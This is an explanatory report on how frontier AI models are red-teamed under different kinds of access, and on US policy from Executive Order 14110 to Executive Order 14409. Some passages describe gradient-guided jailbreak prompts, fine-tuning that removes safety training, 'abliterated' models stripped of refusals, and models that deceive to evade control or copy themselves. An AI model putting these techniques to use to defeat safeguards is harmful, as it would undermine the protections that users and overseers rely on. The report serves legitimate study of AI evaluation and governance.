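# Open and Closed Red-Teaming and Public Peer Review of Frontier AI Models

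## What open and closed testing mean, and why the weights matter

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn most of their abilities from data, so a developer has to test a new model to find out what it will do and cannot just read its code. The developer does some of this testing itself, and government bodies, hired specialists and academics do some too. Sometimes a developer invites anyone on the internet to take part. People call these tests "open" or "closed". They use the same words for the models themselves, but in a different sense, so a closed model can go through a very open test.

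### Weights, and how a model reaches its users

A language model is a very large calculation. A program cuts the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each one into a row of numbers. The model multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, using billions of other numbers, called weights, that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

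Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and nudges every weight so as to make the error smaller. For a single weight w, one step is

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w, the gradient, is the rate at which the error grows as that weight rises. After trillions of tokens, nearly everything the model can do sits in the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind, usually short and on a smaller set of examples, which changes the behaviour of an already trained model. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the opposite.

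A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run, inspect and alter the model. With a closed model, the file stays on servers that the developer or its licensed partners control. Users send text to those servers and receive replies through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

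Some models fall between open and closed, such as those whose weights a developer gives only to approved applicants. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum but treats public download of the weights as the distinction that matters. Many people also use open-weight models on a company's servers without downloading the weights. They are in much the same position as users of a closed model, except that they could run the same model elsewhere.

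### What red-teaming does

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or other AI systems try to find a model's flaws, dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before malicious users do. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as a refusal trained into the weights, a filter that screens requests and replies, or a team that watches accounts for abuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

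OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the steps of a red-teaming campaign. The developer chooses testers to suit the risks it worries about, decides which version of the model they will get, and gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their reports. Its staff then sort the findings and work out which ones show violations of existing rules and which call for new rules.

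A harmless example comes from GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Testers talked to it to discover the risks of speech, a form of interaction with little earlier experience to draw on. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the testers found cases in which the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A checklist written in advance might well have left that out. Once someone has found and recorded such a fault, the developer can build an automatic test for it and run the test on every later version.

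However good the testers are, a testing campaign can prove that a fault exists but not that none remains. It also covers only one version of a model at one time. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Who tests, how deeply, and who sees the results

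Three imaginary companies could each fairly advertise "open testing" and mean different things by it. The first lets four outside specialists work directly with its new model's weights, which is about as deep as access goes, but they agree to report only to its board, so the public learns nothing. The second puts its model behind a chat window, offers prizes, lets twenty thousand strangers try to break it, and publishes every trick that worked. This looks far more open, but the strangers can see only the model's replies. The third lets only its own staff test, gives them full access, and publishes the results, including the embarrassing ones. "Open" describes the testers at the first company, the results at the third, and both at the second.

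The first choice is who may test. Ahmad and colleagues give two main reasons for using outside testers. Outside specialists know things the developer's staff do not, and their judgement is less exposed to a conflict of interest. An external evaluator is any tester who is not on the developer's staff. This includes a paid consultant whom the developer selected and can drop, so an external evaluator is not necessarily independent.

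Two of the best-known external evaluators are government bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and studies how to make them safer. Neither has direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so both depend on developers' cooperation when a model is closed. METR, a research nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' safety evidence. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on AI control, meaning precautions designed to hold even if a model is working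 against the people who run it.

The second choice, depth of access, covers information and time as well as access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats the three separately, because a shortage of information or time can waste the rest. An evaluator with the weights and three days will mostly run tests that already exist. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Information can be just as limited. In one case, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which offered some reassurance but no way to check. Embedded evaluation goes furthest in providing information,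 because external evaluators work inside the developer with access to its systems and staff.

Publication is the third choice, and a tester's employer or government can change it without changing the other two. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but the testing continued. Testers can have good reasons to withhold details, because a report that explains a working jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out. Security researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. This works only if the developer responds. Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems, told CBS News that it had alerted the Chinese developer Moonshot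 to a jailbreak of an open-weight Kimi model and had heard nothing back.

Public peer review is a more demanding form of publication. Independent experts publish their criticism of a developer's safety evidence, and the developer responds publicly. The experts examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and they need not have used the model themselves.

### What each depth of access lets a tester do

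*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares methods using the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics.

With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. She can ask it the same five hundred questions twice, once as a self-described conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the answers. If the answers shift to match the politics she stated, she has found pandering. If they don't, she has learned about only those five hundred questions out of a practically endless supply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still argues for this kind of test, because it captures how the system behaves in practice and keeps working after the developer has rebuilt the model's internals. Developers can also make the test much stronger without revealing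 those internals. They can switch off the filters, show the model's written reasoning, or supply a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse, so that a tester can tell whether the model can't do a task or just refuses to. CAISI announced in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Fine-tuning access lets the tester retrain the model on her own examples. She may never see the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers and give her only the altered model to query. She could now measure how few examples it takes to bring pandering back into a model that had shown none. Fine-tuning can also test for more serious problems, because training a model to refuse often leaves the underlying ability in place. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of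 a model's safety training. A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do if someone altered it therefore has to alter it herself. If the model is open-weight, she is testing it as some people will use it.

White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model produces for a given input) and the gradients. In training, the gradient shows which way to move the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to estimate which changes to the prompt would most raise the probability of a forbidden answer. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker uses the gradient as a guide to which tokens to swap, and repeats the process many times. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person typing into a chat window would be unlikely to find. They can also work on other models. Researchers found some of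 the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed, by developing prompts on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones.

With white-box access, a tester can check for pandering by training a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any list of even-handed answers. They are right, but it will probably not fail often, because a model that can repeat what the user told it must hold that information somewhere. The model could hold the information without acting on it, so a successful classifier would not show that the model panders. These interpretability methods are also still immature. There is now an experiment on how much more testers find when they have the weights.

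A developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights file, by letting them run their analyses through a special interface that keeps the weights on its own servers or in a secured room on its premises. Both arrangements take staff time and carry some risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that even access to token probabilities, which is much more limited, can let a determined outsider work out parts of a model's architecture.

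Reports on testing use these terms loosely, especially "grey-box", which covers anything in between. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, together with documents and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs and prompts without the model's internals. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that an evaluator had grey-box access unless it also specifies what the evaluator could do.

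### What a developer can take back

Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw a month after release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter the same day, search its records for people who exploited the flaw, close their accounts, retrain the model, or take it offline. If the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using the old one. No one can recall the copies already downloaded, and the developer cannot see how people use them.

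Filters and account monitoring run on the server, so they don't apply to a downloaded model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but having the weights also makes it possible to remove them. People routinely do this. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", hobbyists' word for a model stripped of its refusals.

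A developer that hosts its model can act against misuse, but only if it notices the misuse. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts. If they had used a downloaded model, no company would have had accounts to ban. But Anthropic acted only after the misuse had taken place, and hosting provides this advantage only as long as nobody steals the weights.

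For testing, the permanence of a public release is partly an advantage. Once a developer changes or retires a hosted model, nobody outside can repeat an earlier evaluation of it. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so any laboratory with enough computing power can check another's result on the same weights years later, with white-box access and without asking permission. Public release is the only arrangement that gives everyone this access, and the only one a developer can't reverse.

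Whether a release does harm depends on what was available before it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose fraudsters take 100 million dollars a year with the tools they have, and would take 103 million after a new model's release. The marginal risk is 3 million dollars a year, even if the model plays some part in frauds worth 40 million, because most of those would have happened anyway. The baseline is hard to estimate because nobody observes the world without the release, and analysts who assume different baselines will reach different answers from the same test results. The baseline also changes over time. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier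 models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large change that no single release accounts for.

More testers, deeper access and fuller publication each have drawbacks, and making weights public has one that can't be reversed. What did each of these reveal between 2023 and 2026 that a developer testing alone had missed, and was it worth the loss of control?

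## The 2023 executive order and its red-team reporting rule

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed a long order on artificial intelligence, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A few paragraphs of it dealt with the testing of frontier models. The order required some AI companies to tell the government about their red-teaming. That is a much smaller demand than requiring them to red-team their models, which is how people often describe the order.

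An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind a private company only through a power that Congress has already granted. For its rules on AI developers, this order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for securing supplies for national defence. In a summary published within days of the order, the law firm Covington thought the most relevant provision was one that lets the president obtain information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. A power to collect information is a natural basis for a reporting rule, but a less obvious one for telling companies which tests to run.

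### What counts as red-teaming, and which models count

Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as an organised search for an AI system's weak points, often "in collaboration with developers of AI" and under controlled conditions. It describes the work as usually done by dedicated teams that use adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Words like "often" describe normal practice rather than a requirement, so a researcher who attacks a model methodically and never contacts its developer could still be red-teaming. But the drafters clearly had in mind a test that the developer arranges or at least agrees to. The definition sets no condition on who the testers are, how deep their access goes or who sees the results, so two employees using a chat window could satisfy it.

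Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, works across many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, "or could be easily modified" to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

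Safeguards don't affect whether a model meets this definition. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question about dangerous pathogens, and no tester gets past the refusals. The model still counts if it has the knowledge, or if a little fine-tuning would bring it out. This is the right standard for an open-weight model, and a reasonable one for a closed model too, because somebody might steal the weights.

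A developer can't apply the definition until it has tested the model and someone has tried modifying it to see how easy that is, and neither is possible before training. Covington warned that it was unclear how the government would decide which models qualified. The order dealt with the testing problem by placing the reporting duty on companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, and it identified those models by the amount of computing a company will use, which the company knows in advance.

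### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from these companies "on an ongoing basis". The companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and what physical and digital security protected them, a requirement that fit poorly with plans to post weights on the internet. Finally, they had to supply the results of red-team testing and describe any measures they had taken to improve those results.

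The order required companies to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance that did not yet exist. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines that would "enable developers" to carry out such tests, and to help make testing environments available. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on four subjects: whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to acquire and use biological weapons, whether it could discover and exploit software flaws, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself.

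That list covers most of the catastrophic risks that frontier developers still test for. A government that received full answers would have learned a good deal, but all of it would have come from the developers' own reports on tests they had designed and run themselves.

### Did anyone have to run a test?

Under the interim wording, a company that trained a model large enough to fall under the rule but ran no red-team tests on it could have complied by truthfully telling Commerce that it had no results.

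The order never states a duty to run red-team tests, although it is full of instructions that name who must act and by what date. The case for reading such a duty into it rests on the wording for the period after NIST's guidance, when a company had to supply results from "relevant AI red-team testing", without the phrase about tests it had conducted. One could argue that a company can't hand over results without producing them first. But Section 4.4 makes that argument hard to sustain. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how AI might contribute to weapons of mass destruction and to send the president recommendations for overseeing models that posed this risk, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations". The drafters would hardly have asked for advice on whether to require evaluations if they thought the order already required them.

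The Federal Register text mentions external evaluators mainly as people for officials to consult. The Energy Department was to consult them while building its own evaluation tools, and Homeland Security was to consult them for its study. Section 10.1 comes closer to calling for outside tests, but for AI that the government itself uses. It directed the White House budget office to send agencies recommendations on external testing and on independent checks of vendors' claims about their products. No section gave outside testers, or even government ones, the right to use a developer's model, and no section required developers to publish their results. The order's public reporting requirement applied to federal agencies and their own handling of AI.

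Law firms described these requirements differently. Covington wrote that the order "requires red-teaming" and the reporting of information, but every company obligation listed in its summary is to hand over information. Two other firms wrote about the rule that Commerce later proposed to carry out the order. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* describes reports on the "outcomes from red-teaming efforts". The most accurate of the three descriptions is in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), which calls the proposal "limited to reporting obligations".

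The reporting duty could still have led to more testing. A company that had to tell the government it had never checked whether its model helped with biological weapons would have expected questions, and some companies would have run the tests to avoid them. But they could have run superficial tests and reported them as red-teaming. The duty gave no assurance that the tests were good, which outside evaluators are meant to provide.

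### The 10^26 line

Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters the duty would cover. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

A developer can estimate this figure in advance. During training, each token passes forward through the model, and each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four more operations. So for a model with N weights trained on D tokens,

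training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some smaller parts of the calculation, but it is close enough for a threshold expressed as a power of ten.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta trained the model with 38 per cent of the computing power set as the threshold. To reach the threshold, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens for a model of this size, or more than a trillion weights with the same data. One of the most capable open-weight models of 2024 therefore did not trigger the duty to report red-team results, although it had far more than the tens of billions of weights in the definition. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded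 the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

The proposed rule also specified how to count operations. Computer chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which the rule would count as two operations. Otherwise, a company could count the step as one, describe a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 7.5 × 10^25, and conclude that it had nothing to report.

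For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. A model with 7 billion weights would cross it after about 2.4 trillion tokens, although 7 billion weights is too few to meet the definition in section 3(k). The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, one would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real clusters run more slowly than their theoretical maximum, but a company that owned one could still train a reportable model within a few months, so it made sense to require reports on clusters too.

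Computing power is a good basis for deciding which companies must report, because a company knows the figure before training starts, officials can check it against the hardware, and small firms never come near the threshold. It is a much weaker measure of danger. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, criticised numerical measures in *Recommendations*, part of the report it produced under the order. NTIA noted that Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million weights. NTIA thought such numbers were useful for first identifying models that deserve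 a closer look, but wanted officials to consider other evidence as well, including a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce at first carried out the reporting duty through a mandatory survey, so the order produced at least one round of compulsory reporting. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which studies defence industries and administers export controls, sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The recipients were companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

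The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made this permanent. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, including some about red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. Mayer Brown noted that a company could face a fine of up to $10,000 or a prison term of up to a year for failing to comply. The fine would have been negligible for firms of this size.

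Under this timetable, the government would have learned about some models before they existed, because a notice due on 15 April would cover training planned up to 15 October. But the reporting dates were fixed and did not depend on when a company released its models. A developer could finish testing a model in late May, release it in June, send its next notice in July and answer the bureau's questions in August. That delay might be tolerable for a closed model. If the developer had published the weights in June, officials would have received the results two months too late to act on them.

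The answers would also have stayed secret. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, and the Federal Register notice promised companies that protection. The protection was reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens should not be published. But outside scientists could not check the developers' methods, and the public cannot tell whether the January survey revealed anything the companies had missed.

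The same notice quotes a wider power in the act, which lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property". Whether that power would cover testing a company's model is a legal question, and neither the order nor the proposed rule used it that way.

### Open weights and the NTIA report

Section 4.6 dealt with models whose weights are widely available, "such as when they are publicly posted on the internet". It cited substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. It imposed no restriction, but required Commerce to consult companies, academics and the public, and to send the president a report with recommendations within 270 days. NTIA produced the report in July 2024.

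NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence about their marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It argued that a ban would make this evidence harder to gather, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about open-weight models by using them.

NTIA considered several possible restrictions. In the strictest, the government would stop a model from reaching the public, even through an API. Less drastically, it could let developers offer a model only on their own servers, require a licence before release, reserve the weights for approved researchers, or make the sites that host models keep certain weights off their platforms. NTIA thought that all of these would burden open developers heavily, need significant evidence of risk, and work poorly if other countries did not adopt something similar. In many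 cases, it thought, acting further downstream would be more effective, for example by controlling the physical materials a weapon requires or improving the filters that catch fraudulent email.

NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence of the risks, monitor it against thresholds set beforehand, and act when a threshold is crossed. For each risk, officials would list warning signs, the level at which each becomes serious, and responses they had already thought through. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and said that building this capacity was a large part of the recommendation.

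One objection to waiting for evidence about open-weight models is that some of it will come from models that have already been released and can't be withdrawn. NTIA accepted that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open-weight model, and that restrictions work best before that happens. Its solution was to monitor closed models. They have tended to reach new abilities first, so tests on them can show what open-weight models will soon be able to do. NTIA called the time between a closed model reaching an ability and open-weight models catching up the "policymaking runway".

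Monitoring is a good idea, but it only works if it gives the government enough warning to react. The AI Security Institute's 2026 figure for that warning time was four to seven months for cyber tasks. Commerce took more than ten months after the executive order just to propose a reporting rule, and a proposal to restrict the release of weights would have met far more resistance. Officials could move faster if they had agreed on thresholds and responses in advance, as NTIA wanted, but without that preparation they would mostly learn of dangers too late to prevent them.

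NTIA's plan also depended on someone other than the developer testing the closed models. NTIA recommended that the government encourage independent or official audits of certain closed models and require them where it had the authority, and that independent researchers get access as well. For open-weight models, it recommended that the government decide which ones need testing before release and publish the results as far as possible. The order had required none of this. NTIA's report, prepared under the order less than a year later, recommended these measures even though it opposed restricting open weights.

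### What ended in January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then NIST had produced draft guidance, and the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that later became CAISI, had made early testing agreements with developers. Commerce had run its survey and published its proposed rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024.

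The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect red-team results, along with its definitions and thresholds. Commerce kept the underlying power, which Congress had granted in the Defense Production Act and an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated to the department. A later administration could therefore send out another survey without new authority from Congress. Government testing could also continue, because developers had agreed to it voluntarily and the revoked order had never required them to give outside testers access.

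An export control rule from the last days of the Biden administration reused the 10^26 threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models and also used training compute as a stand-in for capability. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Government testing of frontier models continued by agreement with the developers, and in 2026 it became the subject of another presidential order, Executive Order 14409.

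## The 2026 executive order and classified government testing

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a little over sixteen months after he revoked the Biden order, which had required companies to report on their own tests. The new order invites companies to let the government test their models before release. This is closer to outside scrutiny, but companies can decline, the tests cover only cyber abilities such as hacking, and the standards are classified.

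The narrow focus came from events that spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and the company limited the model to selected partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes reports that an early draft of the order would have made government vetting mandatory. In May, Trump rejected a draft that gave the government 90 days of access to a model. He called off the signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he later signed gives the government 30 days.

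### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out the testing programme. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the programme. The NSA is the government's signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

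The order required the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, it might use a hundred programs with known flaws and give a model one point for each program it breaks into. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

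They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for the developer's secrets. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early and use it to better secure critical infrastructure.

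The order counts the 30-day window back from the release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public release. This is sensible, because a partner's copy or account could leak. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also be within the terms. The order does not require the developer to wait for the results or to fix anything the agencies find.

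Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as a legal basis for blocking a release. The clause doesn't bind Congress, or a later president relying on some other power.

The order never uses the term red-teaming, and it neither requires the NSA to do it nor prevents it. Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, which measures what a model can do on tasks chosen beforehand. A red team changes its approach as it learns, and often tries to defeat safeguards as well as measure abilities. The order also doesn't specify the depth of access, which could mean a chat window, a version of the model without refusals, or the weights.

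The threshold also doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons or the risk that a model might escape human control. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. CAISI can still test for such risks under its voluntary agreements with developers, but the order adds nothing to those agreements.

The table sets the order beside its predecessor.

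| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set its own definition | Cyber ability above a classified threshold determined by the NSA director |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on real or virtual events, self-copying | Cyber abilities only |
| Who tests | The developer | The government, if the developer agrees |
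| Duty or choice | Duty to report results, but no duty to run tests | Choice throughout |
| Who sees results | The Commerce Department, in confidence | Federal agencies, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Open weights | Same reporting duty as closed models, plus a study of the risks | Not mentioned in the order; reportedly exempt under the August framework |

The 2023 order required developers to disclose alarming test results, but under the 2026 order a developer with such a result can decline government testing. Developers that do take part are tested by a government body they don't pay and can't dismiss, which the 2023 order didn't provide for. This is probably an improvement for cyber risks, as long as the leading companies keep volunteering. The reporting duty for the other risks on the 2023 list is gone, and the new order doesn't replace it.

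Companies may find it hard to refuse to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become expected standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The firm also pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the threshold.

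### Who checks the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process could notice. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessment while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work.

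This would be an improvement, because a second group of specialists could catch technical mistakes. It would protect less against political pressure, because the government funds the centres and Liu would have the Defense Department designate them. They would be independent of the developers but not of the officials whose standard they were checking.

Liu also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model two months before its rivals gains a commercial advantage as well as a head start on finding and repairing its own weaknesses. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in the choice as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic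 a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic had sued. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. This would barely reduce the programme's secrecy, because a list of qualifications contains no information about how to attack a computer.

### The August framework and its exemption

The administration finished the framework almost on schedule. A White House official confirmed this in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but gave no details of its contents. Officials went through it with technology companies at a closed meeting on 4 August.

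Reports the next day described a large exemption. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the framework would leave out open-weight models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported an exemption for open models. The text of the June order contains no such exemption and does not mention open weights.

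The evidence about Chinese models is thinner. In *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, unnamed people familiar with the meeting said the White House had told US companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested under the framework. The report quotes no official saying this publicly. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, spoke on the record at a conference in Las Vegas, but about American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". He also argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

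The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models. A voluntary test before release would require a company such as Moonshot to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Once the weights are public, US officials can test them without asking anyone, as CAISI did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The exemption matters more for American companies, because they might well have agreed to a test before release.

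Cairncross's remarks are the closest thing to an official reason for leaving those companies out. Officials want American open-weight models to compete with the many cheap Chinese ones on the market, and a review could slow the American models down. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open-weight models help AI's long-term development and its security. NTIA's 2024 argument also applies here: tests on closed models give officials some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

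These are good reasons not to review every open-weight model, but the framework applies only to models above the NSA's cyber threshold, so a small developer with an ordinary model would have nothing to submit. The exemption therefore matters only when an American open-weight model is capable enough at hacking to be covered. Testing such a model before release is more valuable than testing a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards. Officials can use the early warning from closed models to estimate when such a model will arrive, but not to determine whether a particular one is safe to publish.

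Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, so the exemption was a setback for him. His company sells closed models and would gain if its open competitors faced more scrutiny, but that doesn't weaken the argument about irreversibility. Some officials in Washington had considered restricting open-weight models, and technology companies objected strongly.

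### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. He supported the NSA's role and accepted that foreign adversaries might steal technology, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

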